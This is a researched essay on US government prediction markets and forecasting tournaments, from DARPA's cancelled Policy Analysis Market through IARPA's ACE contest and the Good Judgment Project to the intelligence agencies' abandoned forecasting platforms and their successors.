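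At their press conference on 28 July, Dorgan called the market "unbelievably stupid", and Wyden called a federal betting parlour on atrocities ridiculous and grotesque. The next day the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*, and the Senate Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, attacked the plan in a floor speech (Congressional Record, *Trading in Death*, 2003). Republicans did not defend it. Pat Roberts of Kansas, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said it defied common sense (The Washington Times, 2003). DARPA withdrew the plan that same morning.

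Accounts differ on when Poindexter resigned. Hanson's archive dates his resignation to the day after the cancellation, which would be 30 July. Wyden and Dorgan responded to it on 31 July, in *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of “Terrorism Information Awareness” Program* (2003), and the *Washington Post* reported it on 1 August under a headline that he was "to Leave" his job. The news therefore seems to have come out on 31 July, two days after the cancellation and before he had left. At the end of September, Congress cut the funding for most of his office's programmes.

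### What the senators got right and wrong

Hanson writes that the two senators "falsely" accused the team of planning to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The regular contracts support his account, since they covered quarterly measures of whole countries. Looney, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School and had no part in the project, also concluded that contracts on assassinations and terrorist acts were unlikely ever to open.

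But DARPA's own descriptions of its programme gave people reason to believe the senators. Its May report told Congress that FutureMAP would answer questions such as "Will terrorists attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year?" The report also described a pair of contracts, one paying $1 if an attack took place and the other paying $1 if it did not. When the senators went public, the Pentagon defended the market as a way to learn about terrorists' plans, according to KSL, a Utah broadcaster, although Hanson remembers DARPA saying nothing that day. Even DARPA's cancellation notice, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), described the research as a way to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks".

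The senators were also right that people could have bet on deaths. At a second press conference, after the cancellation, Dorgan said it was obscene to let people bet on how many US soldiers would die while soldiers were dying in Iraq (transcript in Federal Document Clearing House, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003). The global contracts in the designers' paper included US military deaths and deaths from terrorism. The rules did not ban contracts on assassinations and left it to the staff to reject them.

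Other parts of the attack were careless. Daschle told the Senate that the website listed a biological attack on Israel, but the senators' letter to Poindexter, which Scoop published, had taken that example from DARPA's report. The report covered both small markets for 15 to 20 invited experts and the long-running public market in published data, and DARPA had not made clear which of the two the bioweapons question belonged to. Daschle also read out figures from a mock-up screen, such as 23 cents for the overthrow of the king of Jordan, as if the Pentagon had proposed them as opening prices.

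The criticism of the market's cost was exaggerated. By Wyden's own account, in the transcript *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), DARPA had spent about $600,000 on the market and planned to spend about $150,000 more. The $8 million that Daschle denounced was the budget request for all of FutureMAP over the next two years.

Wyden worried most about who would trade. He said that terrorists could join anonymously, bet on attacks they were planning, and either mislead the authorities or raise money for al-Qaeda. He was partly right about the anonymity. Only the bank holding the deposits would know who the traders were, because the designers thought that some of the best-informed people would not otherwise take part.

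The fundraising fear was much less reasonable. Wyden gave the example of a contract that costs 5 cents and pays $1. At that price, someone who spent up to the $100 limit Looney describes would collect $2,000 if the event happened, and less in practice, because each purchase raises the price. The fear of deception was more reasonable. Hanson's team had been running laboratory experiments on price manipulation from the start, and DARPA's director named manipulation by adversaries as an unsolved problem when he cancelled the project. A limit on stakes does not settle whether it is wrong in principle to profit from such events.

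The director's other stated reason for cancelling the project was that a market might not survive if the authorities used it to prevent attacks. If a rising price leads the government to stop an attack, the traders who predicted it lose their money, so they have little reason to bet on it. This is a problem for contracts on attacks, the kind of market the critics had described, but Looney thought it hardly applied to the contracts that Net Exchange intended to offer.

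Neither side had made much effort to learn what the other knew. Wyden told reporters that he was relying on "the Web site alone". Hanson complains that nobody from Congress asked whether the accusations were correct or whether the team could drop the offending parts. But Wyden said he had written to DARPA after the May report with questions that covered this programme and had never received a reply.

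### A market without a track record

The Policy Analysis Market has no accuracy record because it never opened, though people sometimes cite it as an accurate forecaster that politicians silenced. The only trading took place in laboratories and in the student simulation. Even so, the website carried a chart that ranked markets above analysts' reports at predicting hostilities. That ranking was an expectation based on other fields.

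Looney thought DARPA had oversold the plan by putting too much faith in the theory that market prices quickly reflect all available information. Supporters of markets like to cite the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after which shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, fell much further than those of the other main contractors, months before the official inquiry reached its verdict. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, shares in the company that by then owned Thiokol again fell most, by almost the same percentage, but suspicion soon settled on foam insulation from a different firm. Looney expected a market on the Middle East to be useful for slow background matters, such as economic growth or a royal succession, and much less useful for warning of attacks.

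The market also might not have opened on time. The blogger Daniel Davies (2003) pointed out in *Hayekian markets reconsidered* that the website consisted of five static pages, with live trading supposedly two months away, and that nobody seemed clear about who could trade or how the market would settle accounts. A commenter on the economics site Econlib (2005) raised the same doubts with Hanson, asking about clearing arrangements, dispute procedures and tax rules. Hanson replied that the software had passed laboratory tests, that the team was well on the way with the rest, and that the first 100 users had been a month away. Net Exchange had delivered other markets, though the commenter noted that these were mostly procurement systems for businesses. A trial with 100 people looks feasible, given the tiny stakes and a sponsor to cover the losses, but opening a public exchange to 10,000 anonymous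 traders by January looks unrealistic.

### Did better-informed journalists like it more?

Hanson later tried to settle the argument with data. In Hanson (2005), in *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, he reasoned that if better-informed journalists leaned towards one side of a controversy, that side was probably right. Independent raters read 396 pieces of media coverage and scored how favourable an impression each gave of the market, on a seven-point scale. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that a piece was well informed:

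- It mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge.
- It appeared longer after the uproar.
- It was longer.
- It was news and not opinion.
- The periodical was more prestigious.
- The periodical came out less often, monthly instead of daily, for example.

All six were associated with more favourable coverage. According to his fitted equation, a 2,000-word news article that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly 100 days after the uproar would give a solidly favourable impression.

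The finding fits the course of events, since the first reports mostly repeated the senators' description. But Hanson had designed the market, so he had a stake in the answer, and some of the six signs may measure something other than knowledge. The people with firsthand knowledge were largely the project's own staff, and articles that quote them will tend to give their side. By November, journalists who still thought the market was a ghastly idea had no reason to return to a canceled project, while those who thought it might have worked had a fresh angle. One reader of the Econlib post suggested instead that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea.

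Knowing more about the design also answers only some of the objections. A reporter who learned that stakes were limited would stop worrying that al-Qaeda would get rich, but she might still think the Pentagon should not take bets on the deaths of its own soldiers.

### Would it have survived without Poindexter?

The surveillance scandal probably explains the timing. FutureMAP had run for a year and a half without attracting much attention, and the senators were scrutinising Poindexter's office because of the fight over Total Information Awareness. The Senate had already voted to cut the office's funding before either of them held a press conference about the market. If DARPA had housed the research elsewhere, the trial would quite likely have opened in September.

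The scandal is a weaker explanation for how quickly the market ended. DARPA had defended Total Information Awareness through months of criticism, but it gave up the market overnight. The market was tiny, which made it easy to drop, and no change to privacy rules could have answered the objections to it. Daschle spent most of his speech on the idea of trading in death, and Poindexter came up only near the end, when a colleague asked about him. Roberts had no obvious reason to help the Democrats embarrass a Republican administration. The timing was also bad, because the congressional report on the intelligence failures before 11 September had come out the week before.

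Private exchanges were taking similar bets at the time. Looney quotes the head of TradeSports, a commercial betting site, about its market on whether Saddam Hussein would be caught by the end of September. The senators left that market alone and objected above all to the government's sponsorship. A public, Pentagon-sponsored market in US military deaths would probably have caused an uproar whenever a reporter or senator noticed it.

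An internal market for government analysts would have avoided most of this, and Looney later recommended one. Hanson's team had considered an internal market but chose a public one because the law made it hard for agencies to pay one another on bets, and because no single agency was interested enough to host the market. The intelligence agencies later ran a play-money market for their staff.

Hanson's combinatorial design was also used again. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a market in foreign events that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, supported from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 300 users a month and about 100 questions open at a time. It paid users for taking part but not for being right, so nobody could profit from a death.

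## How accurate were the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments?

DAGGRE, the market that used Hanson's combinatorial design, was one of five entries in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a competition that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015 to find out how well crowds can forecast world events. Unlike the Policy Analysis Market, ACE left a long record of scored forecasts. The record is good, though people often claim more than it supports.

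IARPA said in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* that it wanted to make intelligence forecasts much more accurate, precise and timely by combining the judgements of many analysts. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* points out that the intelligence agencies did not systematically score their own estimates, so IARPA had little to compare the new forecasts with. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had scored about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts for a 2005 book and found that they struggled to beat simple statistical models. Those experts were anonymous and were not competing, whereas ACE tested how good forecasts could become when people tried hard to be right.

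### The contest

Five university-based teams each recruited their own forecasters and submitted daily probabilities on the same questions. The intelligence agencies wrote more than 200 questions for the first two years, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), IARPA tried to pick questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%, so that teams could not score well just by dismissing far-fetched events.

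The benchmark was the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat the other teams by 30% to 70%. *ACE Forecasting*, a US government account, reports that the project improved on the benchmark by about 70% after two years, more than the other four teams combined.

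These percentages are reductions in the Brier score, on the doubled scale. Kokotajlo gives examples of what the scores mean. A forecaster who is always 80% sure and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, about the middle of the field. One who is always 93% sure and right 93% of the time scores 0.13, close to the project's combined forecasts.

Mellers and Tetlock's group, Good Judgment, competed against rival universities only in the first two years, though it is often said to have won all four. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams, as Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* recounts, and Good Judgment continued competing against control groups and intelligence analysts. Four of the five teams had struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters, so some of Good Judgment's early margin probably came from having a larger and more committed crowd.

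### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during the tournament's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who received $150 for taking part regardless of how well they did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone, alone but with sight of other people's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market. Because assignment was random, better forecasters could not choose to join teams.

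The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning online. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the 60 most accurate people, the top 2%, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

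| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped throughout. Training helped people who worked alone, but among teams it made a clear difference only in the middle period. A later review, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), reports that training had a modest effect of 6% to 11% in each of the four years, and that teams beat people working alone every year.

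Some experts whom the researchers consulted had expected the superforecasters to fall back towards the average, as they would if their lead had come from luck, but as a group they did not. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, found that more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

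Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of ordinary teams, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6, and answering 95 questions compared with 61. The project kept no equally talented group outside the elite teams for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effects of talent from those of effort, good teammates or the flattering title. It does show that the project could identify people in one year who would forecast well in the next.

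Even good forecasters were sometimes overconfident or surprised. Events that people gave a 100% chance in the early days of a question happened only about 70% of the time. One question asked whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

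### Why the formula mattered most

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) estimates that better recruits, training, and teams or markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35% over a plain average. These estimates use different baselines, so they can't be added to get the total improvement, but the statistical methods clearly contributed the most.

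The researchers first combined forecasts by taking their mean or median. They then gave more weight to forecasters with better records and to recent forecasts, because people who update tend to have better information. Finally, they extremized the average, moving it closer to 0 or 1 by raising its odds to a power.

Extremizing, or moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, though it can look like manufactured confidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two forecasters each find a clue that alone justifies a 70% forecast, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is also 70%. If the clues are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. Extremizing the average by squaring its odds gives the same answer. But if both forecasters had read the same newspaper article, there would be only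 one clue, and 70% would be right.

The project's data fit this explanation. Mellers and colleagues reported in a 2023 review that heavy extremizing worked best for a large crowd of people who worked alone and had different pieces of information. Ordinary teams, whose members shared what they knew, needed less, and superforecaster teams needed none.

The method can also push a forecast the wrong way. If such events usually happen 10% of the time and two people with independent clues both say 30%, the correct combined forecast is 62%, because each clue raises the probability. Squaring the odds instead lowers the forecast to 16%, because the formula measures confidence from 50% rather than from the usual rate. The 2023 review describes a related danger with rare, extreme events, where a calm history makes a low forecast look safer than it is.

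### Secret reports against a secret market

The agencies also ran the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a play-money market on a classified network. It had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom traded often. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared its accuracy with that of the agencies' usual written reports.

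Intelligence reports rarely state probabilities as numbers. In a typical one, analysts might assess "with moderate confidence" that a country faces a greater risk of violence. Stastny and Lehner took 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014, turned their forecasts into 99 questions and posted these on the market. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability each one implied, regardless of their own views. One to four of them judged each question.

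The market was more accurate than the reports. Its probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities the readers inferred from the reports. A perfect forecast would score 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.5. Traders had newer information, because the questions usually went up at least a month after the report came out. But when the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later events, the error fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also smallest on the questions with the longest delay, where one would expect it to be largest if newer information explained it.

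Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Only 4 of the 15 events that the market gave a chance of around 70% happened, compared with 8 of 24 for the reports. The reports were also so vague that on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more.

David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, doubted that the readers had measured the reports at all. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), he noted that they had first written down their own forecasts, which correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then attributed to the reports. He also found, though the original article had not reported it, that the readers' own forecasts, made alone and before reading, were about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188 on the simple scale. After reading, they scored 0.150, slightly better than the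 market, though the difference could be chance. Mandel concluded that the study had mostly compared the market with five individual analysts, whose accuracy dropped when they had to guess what the reports meant.

The two researchers replied that a correlation was to be expected, since both sets of numbers concerned the same events. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies out a weather site's forecast will produce two similar lists even if they copy accurately. A fairer test compares the probabilities a reader took from the reports with other readers' beliefs. That correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own beliefs, so they attributed only about 12% of the variation to bias. They added that a phrase such as "fair chance" has no true numerical value, and that they had measured the reports as readers understood them.

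The reply deals well with the correlation but not with Mandel's other finding. The study is decent evidence that readers get poor probabilities from vague reports, and that a market avoids this problem by producing numbers itself. It is not evidence that the forecasters in the classified market did better than a good analyst working alone. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts using conventional methods, which would be a more conclusive test.

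### Did amateurs beat analysts who had secret information?

The tournaments are best known for the claim that amateurs beat professional analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. The claim first appeared in a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013, in which David Ignatius cited a participant in the project and wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. The following April, The Washington Times (2014) repeated the claim from NPR, describing it as a finding about the top 1% of 3,000 ordinary people.

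The main evidence is a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with the classified market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method scored 0.15, which was 34.7% better than the market's 0.23. These results cannot be the whole basis of Ignatius's column, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when it appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, say they do not know what he saw. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasting, and they concede that imprecise wording on its website added to the confusion.

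The 34.7% comes from a method that pooled ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, weighted them by their records, expertise and test results, and then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, so it doesn't measure how superforecasters alone did against analysts. Goldstein's group picked this method as the best of many after seeing the results, which makes it look slightly better than it is, although several others came within 2%.

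The two sides of the comparison also differed in both their forecasters and their method of combining forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the consultancy Arb, points out that Good Judgment's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market on these questions, and that a plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. This suggests that Good Judgment's formula for combining forecasts produced most of the 34.7% gap. Consistent with this, Tetlock has said that the project beat the classified market by about the same margin as superforecasters beat the project's own outside market. Nobody polled the analysts and combined their answers with the same formula, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained.

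Traders on the classified market may not have been experts on the questions they answered, either. A specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the rouble. The evidence supports only the claim that a well-designed poll of outsiders beat a thinly traded market of insiders by about a third over one year. Even matching the insiders' market would be impressive for volunteers using public information, and the result should make agencies doubt that secret information improves accuracy much on questions of this kind.

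### Later tests and the limits of the evidence

IARPA followed ACE with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined people with statistical models. One team showed forecasters a model's predictions for quantities such as the price of petrol in Nairobi, then weighted the human and model forecasts by past accuracy and by how closely they agreed. The combined forecasts were more accurate than the human forecasts alone, according to the 2023 review. Models suit such questions because they can draw on a long series of past prices. They would probably help less in forecasting a civil war, which has no comparable data.

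In a later analysis of the ACE data, Atanasov and colleagues compared two market designs on 147 questions with more than 1,300 forecasters and found that Hanson's automated market maker was more accurate than an ordinary auction. The 2023 review describes a statistical model, also applied to the ACE data, that attributes the gains from training, teamwork and elite teams to less bias, better information and less noise (random scatter in people's judgements). More than half of the gains came from less noise, which surprised the researchers because they had designed the training to correct biases.

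All this evidence comes from questions about the near future. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that ACE's questions typically resolved within 12 months. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so their advantage extended across most of that range. Kokotajlo thinks geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years out and much less so at five, ten or twenty. The tournaments did not test forecasts of five years or more, which would have taken longer to score than the programme lasted.

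ACE also did not test whether anyone made better decisions. IARPA judged the teams on their Brier scores, and no official had to act on a forecast. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment says the forecasts add little where public odds already exist, as with oil prices, or where the outcome depends on classified information.

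The written reports may also have been useful for their analysis, which a probability alone does not provide. In 37 cases, Stastny and Lehner's readers moved their own estimates away from a report's forecast after reading it. Their estimates became more accurate in 32 of those cases, apparently because the readers learned something from the analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

Ukraine's wartime government may now provide a better test. According to a July 2026 column in Jewish World Review, the Swedish Defence Research Agency runs a prediction poll called Glimt with the Ukrainian government and sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers directly to Ukrainian intelligence.

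## Why did the intelligence agencies not keep their forecasting platforms?

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, the play-money market on the US agencies' classified network, ended because no office would take responsibility for it. Over ten years, about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it, and Stastny and Lehner found its prices more accurate than the agencies' written reports. It ended so quietly that Ciocca and colleagues' 2022 list of US forecasting programmes and their closing years gave no closing year for it.

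*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) traces the history of the agencies' prediction market, which IARPA and the office that sets the agencies' analytic standards launched in 2010. Users traded points instead of money because the agencies wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. An analyst who had bet $500 on a coup would have a financial reason to slant her reports about it.

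IARPA pays for research and expects another part of government, which officials call a transition partner, to take over whatever works. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, at first agreed to take over the prediction market but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a finished service was not their job, and the funding expired in 2020.

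By then few analysts were using the forecasts. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, or at best one citation for every 9,500 forecasts. This is one person's estimate, but nobody has published a better one. The methods that won the ACE tournament were used even less. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module to analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put the output of a prediction poll into a finished report.

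### Twenty-five interviews

Samotin and her two co-authors interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why the intelligence agencies did not keep their forecasting platforms. The interviewees had all produced or used intelligence, and ranged from regional analysts to an ambassador and a national security adviser. Half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers drew five possible explanations from earlier scholarship and recorded which ones each person's answers supported.

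| Explanation | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, and no office was in charge of them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a numerical probability |
| Doubts about efficacy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know how accurate the forecasts were |
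| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time for a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they did not understand |

The shares add up to 180% because interviewees supported 1.8 explanations on average. The top three explanations had 15, 14 and 12 supporters, so their order means little. Only two people mentioned each of the other two, so the gap between them and the top three is much clearer.

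The interviewees behind these figures probably liked forecasting platforms more than the average analyst does, because the three researchers started with people they knew from forecasting projects or academic work, and some of those people suggested colleagues (snowball sampling). The researchers mainly asked how to get a new forecasting initiative past the research stage and make it permanent, and they counted answers such as "find a senior sponsor" as evidence for lack of interest. They acknowledge that they measured perceptions, not causes.

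All three had also published research with Mellers or Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project. They started by asking why the agencies ignored a good tool, whereas an analyst might have started by asking how good the tool was for analysts. The 2022 study by Ciocca and colleagues isn't independent confirmation either, because Horowitz worked on both studies, both used 25 interviews, and a nearly identical remark about allied governments appears in each.

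### Why an analyst would leave the forecast out

A platform that scores forecasts creates a record of who was wrong. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would be "very apprehensive" about that, and another said that analysts fear being second-guessed and so avoid new techniques that could expose them to criticism. An analyst who enters an 80% chance of unrest is more likely to get an embarrassing score than one who writes that unrest is "possible". The risk comes mostly from taking part in the platform, but citing its forecasts is risky too, because if the crowd disagrees with the analyst and turns out to be right, the report itself will show it.

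The market also gave a junior analyst's trade the same standing as a senior analyst's, and one interviewee called it a "disruptive analytic method" for that reason. People who had built careers on knowing a country well had little to gain from a system that could rank them below an enthusiast from another department.

Using the platforms brought analysts almost no benefit to offset these drawbacks. No agency had the job of introducing new analytic tools across the whole intelligence community, and no manager asked for the forecasts. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". The market attracted users, partly because they enjoyed it, but that didn't get their forecasts into reports. One analyst who never used the platforms saw the participants as "people who were bored" and had no actual job.

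Interviewees gave several reasons for senior readers' indifference to the forecasts. One argued that few major foreign policy choices depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Another thought the platforms made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because their designers favoured questions with measurable answers. A third said that readers struggled with probabilities presented without the reasoning behind them, which neither the market nor ACE systematically supplied.

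That last complaint makes the 8% for lack of transparency look too low. Samotin and colleagues also asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, and most answers concerned the method, the makeup of the crowd or the evidence. These are requests for transparency, even if the people making them did not name its absence as the reason the platforms failed.

Many interviewees thought a senior official who championed the platforms would solve most of these problems. If an undersecretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would supply it. One suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary the president receives, because offices compete to appear in it. Another thought a few stories about forecasts that changed important decisions would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

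The researchers agree and conclude that policymakers' lack of interest is the most fundamental obstacle. This is plausible but difficult to test, because almost any programme that loses its funding can be said to have lacked a champion. A platform that depends on one senior official is also likely to be in trouble when that official is replaced. The market lacked a permanent budget and an office with a mandate, which would have made it safer.

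### The analysts' case

Analysts had better reasons for their indifference than fear and status. Forecasting is only part of their work. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) lists it as one of three things analysts do for policymakers, along with forming judgements and generating insights. The paper treats forecasting as a supplement to established methods such as scenario planning and "red team" analysis, in which analysts reason from an adversary's point of view. Dictus worked on RAND's own forecasting platform, so this modest description comes from an advocate of forecasting.

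An ambassador who asks about the risk of a coup might learn from a prediction market that there is a 15% chance of one before the end of the year. The ambassador also needs to know which officers would lead it, what would push them to act, what signs would come first and whether warning the army would help. A good written report covers these points, so it can be valuable even if its probability is poor, as Stastny and Lehner's readers found. People also can't learn from a single number about a danger nobody has thought to ask about.

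There is still reason to include a numerical probability in a forecast, because words are imprecise. The agencies' analytic standards have tied words to probability ranges since 2015, but "likely" covers 55% to 80%. When Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words.

This seems to clash with the 56% who blamed a lack of interest in probabilities. The most likely explanation is that officials want numbers next to the reasons in the analysis they already read, and have no use for a separate stream of them, which is what the classified market was designed to produce. One policymaker asked for percentages rounded to the nearest five, to avoid overstating their precision.

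Users also complained about the market itself. One interviewee told Ciocca and colleagues that "there was a fair amount of gaming going on" in the classified version. Partly because a market rewards well-timed trades as well as accurate forecasts, they recommended a prediction poll for any future platform.

### Should agencies make analysts cite the forecasts?

If analysts have no reason to use crowd forecasts, the agencies could require them to. When Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it, 60 per cent of respondents said yes.

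Suppose a draft report calls a ceasefire "likely". If the crowd puts the chance at 30%, the rule would require the analyst to explain what the crowd has missed, and readers could judge her explanation. If the crowd puts it at 60%, she would only have to print the figure. Supporters thought the rule would be useful mainly when analysts and the crowd disagreed. One thought it would stop managers from cherry-picking analysis as it went up the chain of command. Another doubted that analysts would put effort into the tool unless they had to.

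Opponents of the rule expected analysts to comply without thinking. One said it would "incentivize checking a box" without teaching anyone that forecasts are useful. Another feared that analysts would take the forecasts less seriously, and a third warned that resistance to the rule could damage the platform in the long run.

Ciocca and colleagues report that members of their working group wanted to require analysts to include the forecasts, but many officials found that too rigid. As a compromise, nearly all of the interviewees thought that analysts who disagree with a forecast should explain why. This fits existing practice, since the National Intelligence Council already prints dissenting views in its assessments.

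The citation rule is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the crowd has forecast the subject of the report. Stastny and Lehner had to write 99 new questions to cover 41 reports. Someone would have to write such questions every week, choose ones that matter to readers and rule on the outcomes. That work needs a permanent office, which the market never had.

Ten interviewees thought the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees all the agencies, should run the forecasting platform. Eight chose the National Intelligence Council, which had already run one and given it up. All the interviewees favoured inviting allies. Of the 18 with an opinion on secrecy, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both classified and unclassified platforms, and three wanted only a classified one.

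### Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

The agencies soon tried again. In autumn 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting platform. The project, INFER, opened a public site in February 2022. It grew out of Foretell, a platform at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A University of Maryland laboratory that works for the intelligence agencies ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, a software company. INFER used prediction polls on subjects such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology.

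On average, the officials and analysts whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. That deadline has not passed, but the project they had in mind made little progress inside government. Two more sites, for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, were supposed to open later in 2022. When RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took over the project in February 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described classified sites as a future goal.

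RAND knew better than its predecessors who would use its forecasts, because its own researchers were the first customers. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), the platform collected 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. Researchers used them to study Russian propaganda before Germany's 2025 election and China's ability to make advanced chip-making machines. An unnamed US government client asked for forecasts about security crises around the world. RAND also hired six of its best forecasters to work directly with its analysts. The overview does not identify any policy decision that changed because of the forecasts.

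In May 2025 RAND (2025) still aimed to make this platform the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on policy questions. That autumn Middlebury, an American college, advertised a student forecasting contest with $10,000 in prizes, which RAND was co-hosting until 15 December. On 16 December Dictus presented crowd forecasting to officials in an OECD class, *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight* (2025).

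The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, leaving a read-only archive of 409 questions, 298 of them scored, and 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people over seven seasons. RAND's closing notice gives neither a date nor a reason, but the contest and the class suggest that the platform shut after mid-December 2025.

The archive also contains 183,752 written rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. The platform therefore collected the reasoning that readers of the classified market had found lacking, but it was still discontinued.

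Loss of funding is one possible explanation. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, provided INFER's seed funding. Its *Request for Proposals* carries a notice dated 25 February 2026 that it is winding down its Forecasting Fund. RAND lists Coefficient Giving among the donors to the division that ran the platform. The timing fits, but neither organisation has publicly linked the platform's closure to the winding down of the fund, and RAND had other donors and government clients.

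Donors had reason to ask what they were getting. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, a former top-ranked player on the play-money site Manifold estimated that the movement had put nearly $100 million into forecasting and asked which decisions had improved as a result. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that has received some of that money, replied that forecasts had informed some very important decisions but that many of the details were confidential. That may well be true, but people who serve intelligence agencies often can't publish the evidence most likely to convince a funder.

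### Britain's platform and the rest of Europe

Ciocca and colleagues suggested Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model. The British government started it in 2020 as a voluntary prediction poll with a public ranking of users and no prizes. By April 2021 it had more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries, and by November it had 19,000. The US platform later partnered with it (INFER, *2023 in review*).

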